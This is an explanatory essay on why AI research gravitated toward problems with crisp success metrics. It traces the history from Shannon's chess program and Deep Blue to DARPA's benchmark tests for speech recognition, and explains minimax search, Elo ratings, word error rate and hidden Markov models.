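# Why AI research gravitated toward problems with crisp success metrics

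## What is a crisp success metric, and why might it bias the record?

Since the 1950s, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have tried to build computer systems that can do things for which people need intelligence. Their best-known successes include programs that beat the strongest human players at chess and Go, transcribe speech, label photographs, predict the shapes of proteins and prove mathematical theorems. These tasks are very different, but in each of them an outsider can tell, with little room for argument, whether the program succeeded. For example, a chess game has a winner, and a transcript can be checked against the words on the recording.

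Much skilled human work has no crisp success metric. Nobody scores how well a teacher wins over a difficult class or a civil servant advises a minister, and such work rarely appears on lists of what AI does better than people. That may be because machines are bad at it, but there are other possible explanations.

A *crisp success metric* is a rule, fixed in advance, that turns an attempt into a score that competent judges agree on. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), which named the field, called a problem well-defined if one can test mechanically whether a proposed answer is valid. Minsky's *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961) adopted nearly the same definition and observed that most of the experimental work it reviewed concerned such problems, such as those in theorem-proving and in games with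 precise scoring rules.

### A chess game and a housing memo

The rules of chess define a win before the game starts, so any two arbiters will record the same result.

Suppose a mayor asks for a memo on making housing affordable, and the memo recommends a two-year cap on rents. Medill on the Hill's *Economists clash over price controls in addressing affordability challenges* (2026) describes four economists debating this kind of proposal at a Washington think tank. Neale Mahoney and Bharat Ramamurti favored carefully designed, temporary caps on essentials such as rent. Tara Sinclair and Ben Harris warned that price controls cause shortages and distort prices, and wanted more building and income support instead. All four were Democratic-aligned, so party politics does not explain the split. If they graded the memo, they would presumably disagree about whether the rent cap should raise or lower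 its mark.

Asking more economists narrows the disagreement but doesn't remove it. The Kent A. Clark Center's *Housing Affordability* reports a 2026 poll on whether limiting large investors' purchases of single-family homes would make home ownership measurably more affordable. On the center's panel of US economists, 75% disagreed or strongly disagreed, 17% were uncertain and 9% agreed. The economists' reasons also differ. In Chicago Booth Review's *Can Washington Tame Home Prices?*, Chad Syverson argues that institutions own about one in 300 single-family houses, too few to matter in aggregate. Fiona Scott Morton, one of the few who agreed, worries about investors cornering small local markets, such as the streets around a university.

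Some of the economists polled also pointed out that affordability and house prices differ, since a policy can help buyers while making life harder for renters. Two graders could therefore agree on every forecast in the memo and still give it different marks, because one cares more about renters. Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, called policy problems "wicked" and the problems of science "tame" for this sort of reason. They argued that a society with many competing values has no objective definition of equity for a planner to aim at. Waiting for results helps only partly, because if the mayor adopts the cap and rents fall, nobody can see what rents would have done without it.

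### What makes a metric crisp

The chess result has four properties that the verdict on the memo lacks. The first is that the standard exists before the attempt. In *Good Benchmarks*, Bercovich (2026) describes a practical test for this, based on work on Terminal-Bench, a collection of computer tasks for testing AI systems. Two experts read the description of a task, and each writes a program that checks answers. If the description is complete, any answer that passes one program will pass the other. Bercovich would reject a task such as "make this game more fun" because the two experts would write different programs or none at all.

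Judges also have to agree, and how often they do depends a good deal on what they are asked. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI company OpenAI, had professionals in 44 occupations compare finished work, such as reports and spreadsheets, without knowing whether a person or an AI system had made it. The experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, also used professional work but broke each piece into an average of 71 pass-or-fail checks, each stating the expected number or required item. Experts applying those checks agreed 99.8% of the time.

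The comparison is rough, because ranking two whole reports is different from checking items on a list, and the agreement figure in the DeepMind study covers only the more heavily weighted items. Still, it suggests that people can make a metric much crisper by writing a checklist. This takes an expert's time (three to eight hours per task in the DeepMind study, including solving the task) and may lose some of the substance. Graders can agree on whether an item is met without agreeing that the list contains the right items. OpenAI's graders could weigh style, structure and relevance as they saw fit, while a checklist covers only the parts of those qualities that its author managed to write down.

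A third property is that grading is fast and cheap. Each comparison in the OpenAI study took an expert more than an hour. With nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks, grading a single AI model took about 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. When a program can do the grading, each answer takes milliseconds and costs a fraction of a cent, according to *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026). At that speed, a program could produce the same number of verdicts in seconds.

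Finally, the judge can be less able than the system it judges. Someone who learned chess last week can see from the final position that the king is under attack with no legal escape, and so know who won, but could not have found the winner's better moves. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to build but which any layperson can try out in a few minutes. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes the same point about protein shapes and mathematical proofs, which people can verify without understanding the mechanism that produced them.

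This last property matters a great deal for claims that a machine has surpassed people. If judging the work took as much skill as doing it, nobody could confirm that a system had surpassed the best human experts.

Many tasks with definite answers are no easier to check than to solve. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), which tested how well language models (AI systems that produce text) check answers, identified tasks where checking takes essentially the same knowledge as solving. It cites an earlier finding that models could improve themselves at Sudoku but not at recalling facts. Preparation sometimes makes checking easier. Wei notes that an answer key makes a competition mathematics problem trivial to mark, though somebody had to produce the key. In other cases, checking is harder than coming up with an answer. Anyone can invent a diet in a minute, but finding out whether it is good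 for people takes years.

A crisp metric is, by definition, fixed in advance and agreed on. In practice, such a metric is most useful when it is quick and inexpensive to apply and when the judge can be less skilled than whoever does the task, but tasks vary widely in both respects. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares dividing tasks into "easy to verify" and "hard to verify" with dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens. A ten-year medical trial and a housing memo are hard to judge for different reasons, because the trial may need only money and patience, while the memo needs people to agree on what they want.

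### Benchmarks, objectives and the word "superhuman"

Researchers usually use a metric as part of a *benchmark*, which is a task, a set of test cases and a metric that they share to compare different systems. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) adds that a community of researchers typically settles on a benchmark. Most benchmarks also have a *leaderboard*, a public ranking of systems by score. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) uses the example of MNIST, a collection of small grayscale images of handwritten digits. The task is to identify the digit in each image, and the metric is the share of correct answers. Current methods reach about 99.87%, or thirteen mistakes in ten thousand images, and researchers now treat the benchmark as solved.

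A score on images that the system has already met would mean little, for the same reason that an exam means little if the students have seen the paper. Researchers therefore use a *held-out test set*: test cases kept back from the teams, so that the score reflects performance on new material. (In the common task framework, a way of organizing research that a US defense agency made standard, a neutral party does the scoring.) Freiesleben and Zezulka write the resulting error rate as

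$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{|D_e|}\sum_{(x_i,\,y_i)\in D_e} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $f$ is the system, $D_e$ the held-out set, $x_i$ a test case and $y_i$ its correct answer. The function $\ell$ gives the penalty for each answer, for instance 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong, and the formula averages these penalties. If there are many test cases, drawn independently at random from one source and not used in building the system, this average is a good estimate of the error on further cases from that source. Any broader claim needs further argument. For example, a low error on MNIST does not by itself show that a system can read a doctor's handwriting.

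An *objective function* is the quantity that a system is built or trained to maximize or minimize. In 1961, Minsky described a basic procedure called hill-climbing, which changes the settings a little, keeps the changes that raise the number, and repeats. The objective function can differ from the leaderboard metric. For example, a company may train a language model to predict the next word of a text and then test it on law exams. When the two are the same, the score directly guides what the system learns.

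A *checker* is a program or procedure that decides whether a proposed answer is correct. A proof checker goes through a formal proof step by step, and a set of software tests runs a program and compares its results with the correct ones. Checkers can accept wrong answers and reject correct ones. Bercovich describes tests that reject correct solutions for not using a particular software library, even though the task never asked for it.

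*Superhuman* means better than the best human experts on a stated task under a stated measure. In the OpenAI study, experts rated 47.6% of the strongest model's work at least as good as a human professional's. Even 90% would not have shown that the model was superhuman, only that it usually matched or beat the professionals who took part, who were experienced but not necessarily the best in their fields. The measure matters too, since a program that is superhuman at winning chess games can still be very bad at teaching chess.

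### Three ways to fill a list

Scorable problems could come to dominate the list of AI successes through a *choice effect*, in which researchers and funders pick problems because they can score them. Suppose a foundation can fund either software that forecasts floods or software that helps divorcing couples reach a settlement. The trustees choose flood forecasting because they can compare each forecast with the height of the river and report a number to their board. Ten years later, flood forecasting is on the list, and divorce mediation is missing even though nobody has found out whether software would be good at it.

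The *progress effect* would operate even if nobody had such a preference, because a score speeds up progress on a problem whatever the reason people picked it. Suppose two equally talented teams with equal budgets are writing software, one to pack parcels into vans and the other to design history courses. The packing team can try ten thousand variants overnight, measure the wasted space and keep the best. The other team tries one course, waits a school year and then argues about whether the pupils understand history any better. Under Wei's "verifier's law", a strong form of this idea, the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. The reasoning is that AI systems learn through a great many small adjustments, and learn most when each one gets a quick and reliable signal. It also helps if the score can rank imperfect attempts. Minsky had already noticed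 that on hard problems most small changes make no difference to the score, which leaves a hill-climbing program with nothing to guide its next step.

The *visibility effect* is that successes may already exist but go unrecorded, because people can demonstrate and cite a success only where there is a score. Suppose a system writes better housing memos than any living economist and also wins every game of chess it plays. Economists would disagree about its memos, just as they disagree about one another's, so only the chess would be listed as a success.

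A benchmark score can fail to reflect an ability. When Singh and colleagues reran a Google model on OpenAI's office tasks without its tool for viewing images, its score barely changed, from 88.1% to 88.2%. On their own benchmark, which they had built around drawings, scans and maps, removing the tool lowered the model's score by 4.6 percentage points. They tried this with only one model, but someone looking only at its office-task scores would have seen no sign that viewing images made a difference.

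The choice effect is about what people worked on, the progress effect about what works, and the visibility effect about what anyone can see. If choice explains why divorce mediation is missing from the list, then putting good people and money into it should produce results. If the progress effect explains it, money alone will bring disappointing results until somebody finds a way to score settlements or to train systems without a score. If visibility explains it, the software may already be good enough, but there is no convincing way to show it yet. The effects can also reinforce one another, as when a funder chooses scorable problems because progress on them has been fast.

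We cannot tell these explanations apart from the list of successes alone. Wei supports verifier's law by pointing out that most proposed benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has so far solved them. But Wei also says that benchmarks that are hard to check would struggle to become popular. If that is right, we would expect a long run of solved, checkable benchmarks whether or not other tasks are harder for AI. The law may well be true, and the argument about how systems learn supports it, but a fair test would have to include the tasks that never became benchmarks.

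Two questions are how much the preference for crisp metrics has determined, through each of these effects, which superhuman achievements exist to cite, and what anyone can infer from those achievements about work that nobody has learned to score.

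## Why did early AI researchers choose chess?

In 1950 Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published the first article on programming a computer to play chess. He thought the problem might have no practical importance, but he hoped that solving it would help engineers build machines for more useful jobs, such as routing telephone calls, translating languages and making decisions in simple military operations.

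Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, gave four reasons for starting with chess. Its rules sharply define the allowed moves and what counts as winning. It is neither trivial nor too difficult to handle. People generally think that playing it well requires thought, so a machine that played well would force them either to admit that machines can think or to narrow their idea of thinking. Finally, chess has separate squares, pieces and turns, which suit a digital computer. In a version for the general public, *A Chess-Playing Machine* (1950), Shannon added that games against people would give "a clear measure" of the machine's ability.

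A crisp success metric was therefore part, but not all, of the appeal from the start. Shannon also noted that the useful jobs on his list have no single right answer. Some electrical filters are better than others, and an engineer may be happy with a good one. Choosing a chess move is similar because in most positions nobody can prove which of thirty or so moves is best, but a chess game also ends in a result that nobody disputes.

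### How minimax search works

In theory, a computer could play perfect chess by following every possible line of play to the end. Shannon estimated that there are about $10^{120}$ of them, so a machine that examined a million per second would need more than $10^{90}$ years to choose its first move. A practical program has to stop after a few moves and estimate who is ahead. For this Shannon suggested a formula, called an *evaluation function*, based on the values that chess players give to their pieces:

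$$f = 9(Q-Q') + 5(R-R') + 3(B-B'+N-N') + (P-P') + 0.1(M-M') + \dots$$

Here $Q$, $R$, $B$, $N$ and $P$ are the numbers of White's queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns, and $M$ is the number of White's legal moves. The primed letters are the same quantities for Black. Further terms cover the kings and badly placed pawns. A positive total favors White.

*Minimax* is a procedure for using these numbers to choose a move. Suppose the two sides are level, White is considering two captures, and Black has two replies to each.

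| White's move | Black's reply | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Queen takes rook | Black takes the queen | 5 − 9 = −4 |
| Queen takes rook | Black moves a pawn | +5 |
| Knight takes pawn | Black moves a rook | +1 |
| Knight takes pawn | Black moves a bishop | +1.3 |

If White takes the rook, a sensible opponent will take the queen, so that move is worth −4, however attractive the +5 looks. Taking the pawn is worth +1, because Black will again choose the reply with the lower score. White therefore takes the pawn. In symbols, if $f_{ij}$ is the score after White's move $i$ and Black's reply $j$, White picks the move that achieves

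$$\max_i \, \min_j \, f_{ij}$$

A program that looks further ahead scores the position at the end of each line of play, then works backward, choosing the lowest score when Black is to move and the highest when White is.

Shannon called a program that examines every move to a fixed depth "type A", and he expected it to play slowly and badly. Looking three moves ahead for each side would take about a billion evaluations, or more than 16 minutes per move even at a million evaluations a second. The program would also stop calculating at misleading moments, such as after a queen has captured something but before the opponent recaptures.

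Claude Shannon preferred a "type B" program, which would ignore moves that looked pointless and follow checks, captures and threats until the position was quiet. Strong players do something similar. When the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess masters to think aloud, one of them considered only 44 positions before choosing a move.

### A rating scale that already existed

Chess organizations had their own reasons for wanting to measure ability, and by the 1960s the US Chess Federation was using a rating system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo. The idea is that the difference between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other. In the version that Regan describes in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, a player rated $x$ points above an opponent can expect to win a share

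$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-x/400}}$$

of the points in a series of games, where a draw counts as half a point. Equal players have $x = 0$, which gives 0.5. For a lead of 200 points, $10^{-0.5}$ is about 0.32, and $p$ is 1/1.32, or about 0.76. Someone who plays ten games against opponents rated 200 points lower should therefore score about 7.6. A score of 9 would raise the player's rating, and a score of 6 would lower it.

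Programmers could put a machine on this scale by entering it in ordinary tournaments. They then had a number to report, and for decades it kept going up. *Computer Chess*, an article in the magazine Dr. Dobb's written around 1993, estimated that the best programs had gained about 40 points a year for twenty years, while the best humans had gained about two. At that pace, a program would take roughly three-quarters of the points from a program five years older. The author extended both lines with a ruler and found that they crossed in 1997, which turned out to be the right year. (The article also suggested that new IBM hardware might get there in 1994.)

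Researchers on other problems had nothing like this. At a conference panel published as *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (Levinson, Hsu and colleagues, 1991), David Wilkins observed that in areas such as language understanding it can be hard to tell whether the latest thesis improves on earlier work. People could see that chess programs were better than last year's, while language researchers had to argue that their work had improved. This visibility effect could be strong even if the two fields were advancing equally fast.

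### Why chess and not checkers or Go?

Checkers and Go also have exact rules and undisputed winners, so a crisp metric alone cannot explain why researchers chose chess. In *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (2011), the historian Nathan Ensmenger looks for the explanation in what people had built up around the game.

Ensmenger's title comes from a remark by the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod in the mid-1960s. McCarthy (1989) recalls in *The Fruitfly on the Fly* that Kronrod may have been defending himself against physicists who objected to the computer time he spent on chess. *Drosophila* is the fruit fly that geneticists bred because it was cheap and reproduced quickly. Their choice of animal affected what they studied, so research on inheritance flourished while embryology was neglected. Ensmenger argues that the choice of chess had a comparable influence on AI.

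Chess players had long recorded their games in a standard notation, which gave programmers a large archive that was easy to convert for a computer. Programmers could store well-known openings in a program and test each change on old games and endgame puzzles. The notation also let people play by mail, so they were already used to opponents they never saw. Tournaments provided an audience and procedures for settling disputes. Chess also had prestige, and many early computer scientists played it. Some employers looked for chess players when they hired programmers. Go, by contrast, had few players outside Asia.

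This account is more convincing about why researchers chose chess over Go than about why they chose it over checkers. Checkers also had tournaments and a world champion, so the argument there has to rest mainly on chess's prestige and larger literature. Ensmenger also has no way to show how much each advantage mattered. Still, his history makes it hard to believe that researchers simply compared several games and picked the one with the best scientific properties.

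Government funders do not seem to have driven the choice. McCarthy explained to a program manager at DARPA, the US military's research agency, how a student's chess program contributed to pattern recognition in general. The manager accepted this but asked that the student's dissertation not acknowledge the agency's support. Computer chess relied heavily on enthusiasts, on companies that wanted publicity and, from 1980, on the Fredkin Prize, which offered $100,000 for the first program to beat a reigning world champion. A $10,000 intermediate prize required a performance rating above 2500, roughly grandmaster level, over 25 consecutive games, which shows how useful the rating scale had become. The programmer Feng-hsiung Hsu announced in AIList Digest (1988) that the machine Deep Thought had met that condition.

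### How tournaments favored brute force

Early programmers tried both of Shannon's approaches. At IBM, Alex Bernstein wrote a selective program in the late 1950s. Around the same time, several researchers found a shortcut called *alpha-beta pruning*, which greatly reduced the computation needed for full search without changing its answer. In the example above, suppose the program has already calculated that taking the pawn guarantees +1. Once it finds that Black can answer the rook capture by taking the queen, it can reject that capture without checking Black's other replies.

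According to Regan, a typical position offers 30 to 40 legal moves, but with good use of such shortcuts, each extra *ply* (a move by one side) multiplies the work by only about six. The article in Dr. Dobb's estimated that an extra ply adds about 100 rating points for programs above master level. On those figures, a computer six times faster would play about 100 points better without any new ideas about chess. Steady rating gains therefore depended on exponential growth in computer speed.

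Selective, or type B, programs did worse in tournaments because they sometimes discarded good moves that looked bad, such as a queen sacrifice that leads to checkmate. Around 1969, the developers behind a leading program stopped discarding moves this way, and the program played better. After their program Chess 4.0 won the US computer championship in the early 1970s, programmers almost completely abandoned type B, according to Ensmenger.

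Ensmenger presents this as the defeat of the human-like approach that Shannon favored. That is broadly right, but Shannon did not want a program to copy a human player. He wrote that its strategy should suit the computer's strengths and weaknesses and should rely more on brute calculation than people do, though he underestimated how much more.

Tournament scores also affected which projects people thought were worth doing. At the 1991 panel, Jonathan Schaeffer, who worked on both chess and checkers programs, complained that the link between speed and playing strength encouraged short-term work. A programmer who made the move generator 10% faster could expect a better result at the next tournament, while one who tried to build a program that learned might go years without results. Schaeffer called most current work "engineering, not science". He also predicted that conventional methods would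 not beat the world champion for a long time.

### Deep Blue's victory

On May 11, 1997, IBM's Deep Blue won a six-game match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½. Kasparov resigned the last game after 19 moves. The machine had 30 processors and 480 custom chess chips, and it evaluated 200 million positions per second, while the master in de Groot's study considered 44 for a whole move. It typically searched six to eight moves ahead. IBM's team won $700,000 for the match, and the Los Angeles Times, in *IBM Deep Blue Team Gets $100,000 Prize*, reported that three of its members then shared the Fredkin Prize. IBM had spent far more than that on the machine, so prize money was probably not its main motive.

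Six games are weak evidence that Deep Blue was superhuman. By the Elo formula, a score of 3½ out of 6 implies a lead of only about 58 points, and an equally strong player would win such a match about a third of the time. IBM dismantled the machine before it had played enough games to get a rating. Later programs are clearly superhuman. Regan gives 2882 as the highest rating reached by Magnus Carlsen, then the world champion, and puts programs far above 3000. Kasparov has written that a smartphone app can now be stronger than Deep Blue.

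Many people responded by narrowing their idea of thinking, one of the two responses Shannon had foreseen. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter said he used to believe chess required thought, but now saw that a machine could play it without thinking.

### Racing fruit flies

John McCarthy, who helped found AI and worked on chess programs, was disappointed by how computers had won at chess. In *AI as Sport*, McCarthy (1997) compared computer chess to what genetics would have been if researchers had spent their time since 1910 "breeding racing Drosophila". He wrote that there would be some science, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies."

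McCarthy named three things that human players do and that he thought programs would need for harder problems. People consider only promising moves. They notice when a move will fail for the same reason as in a similar position, which an early Soviet program could also do. And they divide the board into areas, study each and then consider how they interact. Chess programs could do without these abilities because computers were fast and the board was small. He asked readers to imagine chess on a board 32 squares wide, where he expected that people would play almost as well but programs could no longer search deeply.

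McCarthy objected to what chess tournaments rewarded, not to competition itself. He proposed tournaments with severe limits on computing, such as one second per move on identical machines, so that programmers could win only by having better ideas. This metric would have been just as crisp as the existing one, since a clear score need not reward raw strength.

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, wanted a program that found good moves for the right reasons, as a way to study human thought. Tournament programmers dropped this aim. Ensmenger concludes that chess yielded little fundamental theory about either minds or computation.

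One reply is that the success of brute force was itself a discovery. Many experts had expected it to fail, and the results of the games proved them wrong. The programmer Hans Berliner calls this lesson from chess "profound and widely applicable" in Science News (Peterson, 1997). Monty Newborn, who organized tournaments, adds that competition passed good ideas from one generation of programs to the next while bad ones "fizzled out".

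Some of those ideas also proved useful outside chess. Even Schaeffer credited the field with advances in *iterative deepening*, in which a program searches one ply deep, then two, then three, until it runs out of time. His checkers program, Chinook, used search methods developed for chess and became the effective world champion. But chess accounts for only part of the success of search in general. The Computer History Museum points out that A*, a method common in route-finding apps, came from work on a robot called Shakey.

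Programs that learned are a stronger reply. In a 1950 paper, Shannon sketched a program that would adjust the weights in its evaluation function based on the results of its games, though he doubted that the methods he could think of were practical. During the 1950s, Arthur Samuel of IBM built something similar for checkers. His program compared its quick estimate of a position with the value it got by searching further ahead, then changed the weights to bring the two closer. It improved partly by playing against a copy of itself.

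In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, used a related method for backgammon. His program TD-Gammon used a neural network, a system with many adjustable numerical connections, to estimate the chance of winning from each position. After each move it shifted the earlier estimate toward the later one, and at the end of the game toward the actual result. It started with almost no knowledge of strategy and became very strong by playing against itself. This kind of learning depends on a crisp metric, which backgammon has because its rules determine the winner of every game without a human judge.

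In 1997, however, the evidence for self-play was still limited. Peterson reported that neural networks had generally worked less well in games without dice, including chess and Go. Dice rolls forced TD-Gammon into a wide variety of positions, and a chess program playing itself might never explore such a variety. In 2011, Ensmenger wrote that the best Go programs were still only at the level of advanced amateurs. Five years later, AlphaGo beat a leading professional by combining learning, partly from self-play, with a selective search similar to Shannon's type B. McCarthy had been right that a Go program would need to concentrate on promising moves. He had also thought it absolutely necessary to divide the board into parts, but AlphaGo's designers did not have to program that in.

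Samuel's success with checkers and Tesauro's with backgammon count against the idea that crisp metrics alone caused the narrowing Ensmenger describes, though they do not refute his account, which is about chess. All three games have undisputed winners, but in chess faster hardware was enough to keep winning, and tournaments rewarded only winning. Some chess researchers did explore learning. Hsu told the 1991 panel that strong players' advice had sometimes made Deep Thought worse, and proposed setting its weights statistically from records of high-quality games.

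Another panelist, Tony Marsland, thought the rest of AI should copy the tournaments. Twenty years of championships had shown which methods worked and allowed direct comparisons from one year to the next. He suggested testing theorem provers and translation systems the same way, and asked why researchers in language understanding did not already do so.

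## Why did a US defense agency make researchers compete on one score?

By the time Marsland asked this in 1991, DARPA had been running such tests for four years. It paid for much of the American work on speech recognition, in which a computer turns spoken words into text, and in 1987 it began scoring the systems on shared recordings because funders had stopped trusting the field. In an abstract published by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2011), the linguist Mark Liberman wrote that the tests began as "an attempt to ensure against fraud".

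### John Pierce's attack

The distrust began with machine translation, which Shannon had listed in 1950 among the useful applications that work on computer chess might lead to. In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) reported to the US National Academy of Sciences that machine translation was not very good. According to *Why Human Language Technology (almost) works* (Liberman, 2015), the report was diplomatic. It recommended spending on realistic, short-range goals and suggested that the science of language should come before the engineering. Funders saw the implied criticism, and US support for machine translation fell to zero for more than twenty years.

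The committee's chairman, John Pierce, was a Bell Labs executive who had coined the word "transistor" and supervised the development of the first communications satellite. In 1969, writing on his own, he criticized speech recognition research in a letter to an acoustics journal. He wrote that most people in the field behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers".

Pierce thought a general dictation machine would need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of English. He also objected that a typical researcher built an elaborate system that did very little or failed for obscure reasons, and that nobody learned anything definite from the failure. The statistician Donoho adds in *50 Years of Data Science* that Pierce thought translation researchers were dazzled by theories such as Noam Chomsky's when they should have been checking how well their machines translated.

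DARPA funded speech research anyway, in a program from 1972 to 1975 that used the AI of the day to work out what a speaker meant. One system from this period, Hearsay, took spoken chess moves. According to the Computer History Museum's *Audrey, Alexa, Hal, and More*, its builders chose chess because the game has a well-defined vocabulary, syntax and meaning. That choice made it hard to judge how well the system recognized speech, because a program that relied heavily on its knowledge of legal and sensible moves could turn almost any noise into a reasonable move. In one story about a voice-controlled chess machine, an official barked at it and still got plausible moves.

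Another system, Harpy, met DARPA's target of recognizing 1,000 words by 1976. But Liberman reports that the program still got a reputation as a failure and the agency cut off its funding. Evidently, reaching a numerical target reassured people only if they believed that reaching it meant something.

There was little US research funding for speech recognition or machine translation from 1975 to 1986. Liberman says there was none, which is slightly too strong, since the research company BBN started work on a DARPA speech contract in April 1985.

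### A score in place of trust

DARPA also had trouble judging the AI research it funded. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history based partly on 45 interviews, cites an account in which DARPA's program managers in the 1980s lacked the expertise to assess the work, and researchers had an unspoken agreement not to embarrass one another in front of them. So the managers watched how confident a speaker seemed and whether the rest of the room looked lost. A score would have been useful to them because reading one doesn't require much expertise.

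Accounts differ on who thought of it. Liberman credits Charles Wayne, who was on loan to DARPA from the National Security Agency. Koch and Peterson write that another program manager, Allen Sears, proposed it in 1985, and that Wayne saw its potential and organized the first contest in 1987. DARPA's *Speech Recognition* (1987), the proceedings of a workshop held that March, suggests that Sears played a substantial role. It lists him as manager of the speech program and reports that he opened the meeting by putting performance evaluation high on the agenda.

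Neither man worked out the details alone. David Pallett, of the National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory, had published a paper on testing speech recognizers in 1985. In *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests*, Pallett (1987) describes going over draft procedures the previous summer with the laboratories that would build the systems.

In the mature form of the common task framework, the organizers consult the researchers and then publish a detailed definition of the task, including how they will score it. They release training data for building systems and development data for trying them out, and they hold back a further set for the test. The standards bureau, which became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 1988, writes the scoring software and publishes it at the start. After the test, the teams explain their methods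 to DARPA and to one another.

Requiring teams to share their ideas was a response to Pierce's complaint that nobody learned anything from failures. DARPA could use a score to see which system was best, but without disclosure the losing teams would not have found out why. Sharing was a lot to ask because, in Koch and Peterson's account, the winner got the grant, so teams had to reveal their ideas to people competing for the same money.

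### Counting wrong words

The standard score for speech recognition is the *word error rate*. A person writes down what the speaker said, which gives a reference transcript of $N$ words. A program lines up the machine's transcript with the reference and counts the substitutions $S$ (wrong words), deletions $D$ (missing words) and insertions $I$ (extra words). Then

$$\text{word error rate} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

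Suppose the speaker says 20 words, and the machine gets two wrong, misses one and adds one that nobody said. The word error rate is (2 + 1 + 1)/20, or 20%. A simpler score would be the share of the speaker's words that the machine got right, which is 17 out of 20, or 85%. But that score ignores added words, so a team could improve it by having the machine output extra guesses.

Even counting words required rules. Pallett's conventions counted "Hong Kong" as one word and "Bering Strait" as two. The date 1987 was three words ("nineteen", "eighty" and "seven"), but the number 1987 was six. These choices were fairly arbitrary, but without them two careful scorers could have given the same transcript different scores. In 1988 the organizers added a rule that confusing two words that sound the same no longer counted as an error for systems working without a grammar.

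### The first tests

The recordings for the first tests featured people reading sentences that a naval officer might use to ask about ships, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. The March 1987 round, which DARPA called a dress rehearsal for October, fell well short of the ideal. The organizers cut each test from a planned 1,200 sentences to 100, partly because the systems were slow. When visitors read sentences to the machines in person, the systems processed only three to five in half an hour. The bureau sent the test recordings to the teams, who scored themselves with their own software. Pallett noted that the teams had the text of every sentence in the collection, including the test sentences, and that some had fitted their grammars to that text.

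A grammar here is a set of rules or probabilities about which words can follow which. It helps a speech recognizer by narrowing down what the speaker could have said, as the rules of chess did for the machine in the barking story. Researchers measure this with *perplexity*, roughly the number of words the system has to choose between at each point. The perplexity was about 1,000 with no grammar, but only 10 with a grammar built from the patterns BBN had used to write the sentences. In *Combining Multiple Knowledge Sources for Continuous Speech Recognition*, their final report to DARPA, Schwartz, Barry and colleagues (1989) found that the error rate was typically proportional to the square root of the perplexity, so quadrupling the perplexity about doubled the errors.

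Pallett's rules therefore required teams to report results both with a grammar and without one. Otherwise, a team could have scored well mainly by limiting the word sequences its system had to consider.

*Continuous speech recognition results of the BYBLOS system* (Kubala, Chow and colleagues, 1988) reports one such score. BBN's system, BYBLOS, got just 1.4% of words wrong with the pattern grammar, after training on 28 minutes of speech from each speaker. But BBN's final report acknowledged that the pattern grammar would probably not allow a new sentence that someone familiar with the subject made up from the same vocabulary. An officer who phrased a question in his own way could not have expected an error rate near 1.4%. By June 1988 the organizers had chosen a looser standard grammar for everyone to use.

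### Statistics against rules

Koch and Peterson describe the 1987 contest as a race between two approaches. Raj Reddy's team at Carnegie Mellon University had a rule-based system that first labeled the sounds in a recording and then looked for words that matched them. The team had written more than 150 pronunciation rules to allow for different ways of saying a word. One covered the end of "Columbia", which people say as either two syllables or one.

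BBN used a statistical method called a *hidden Markov model*, which treats each speech sound as a short chain of states. Each state has probabilities of producing various noises and of moving on to the next state. The states are "hidden" because the recordings contain only the noises. In training, the program adjusts the probabilities to make the recordings as likely as possible, given the words spoken. This required only a transcript of each recording, so nobody had to mark by hand where each sound began and ended.

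To recognize a new recording $A$, the program looks for the sequence of words $W$ that achieves

$$\max_W \; P(A \mid W)\, P(W)$$

The first term is the probability of those sounds if the speaker said those words. The second is the probability that someone would say those words, which comes from the grammar. "Sail" and "sale" sound the same, so the first term is the same for both, but in a question about ships the second term is higher for "sail".

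According to Koch and Peterson, BBN's system won narrowly in 1987, to the surprise of everyone involved. The next year DARPA invited five more teams, and the statistical approach beat the rule-based one decisively.

The 1987 result is weak evidence if it comes from the March round. BBN tested its system on four speakers whose voices it had been trained on. About a month later, Carnegie Mellon reported results on different sentences from ten other speakers, using the test set for systems that had to handle unfamiliar voices, which is harder. The tests were also small. The ten speakers' sentences contained 836 words, so a system with a true error rate of 10% would often score a percentage point higher or lower by chance, and could be further off if it had trouble with one or two voices. The 1988 result is more convincing because the margin was larger and more teams took part.

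Later events also suggest that the statistical approach was better. Carnegie Mellon built a statistical system called Sphinx. Meanwhile, BBN tested how many pronunciations of each word its dictionary should contain. To the team's surprise, one pronunciation per word worked best, and even a small set of pronunciation rules made the results worse. Schwartz and colleagues concluded that their models of individual sounds already captured most of the variation, so the extra pronunciations mainly made words easier to confuse. They told the Carnegie Mellon team, and Sphinx improved dramatically once that team removed its alternative pronunciations too. Disclosure was supposed to help rivals avoid plausible mistakes in this way.

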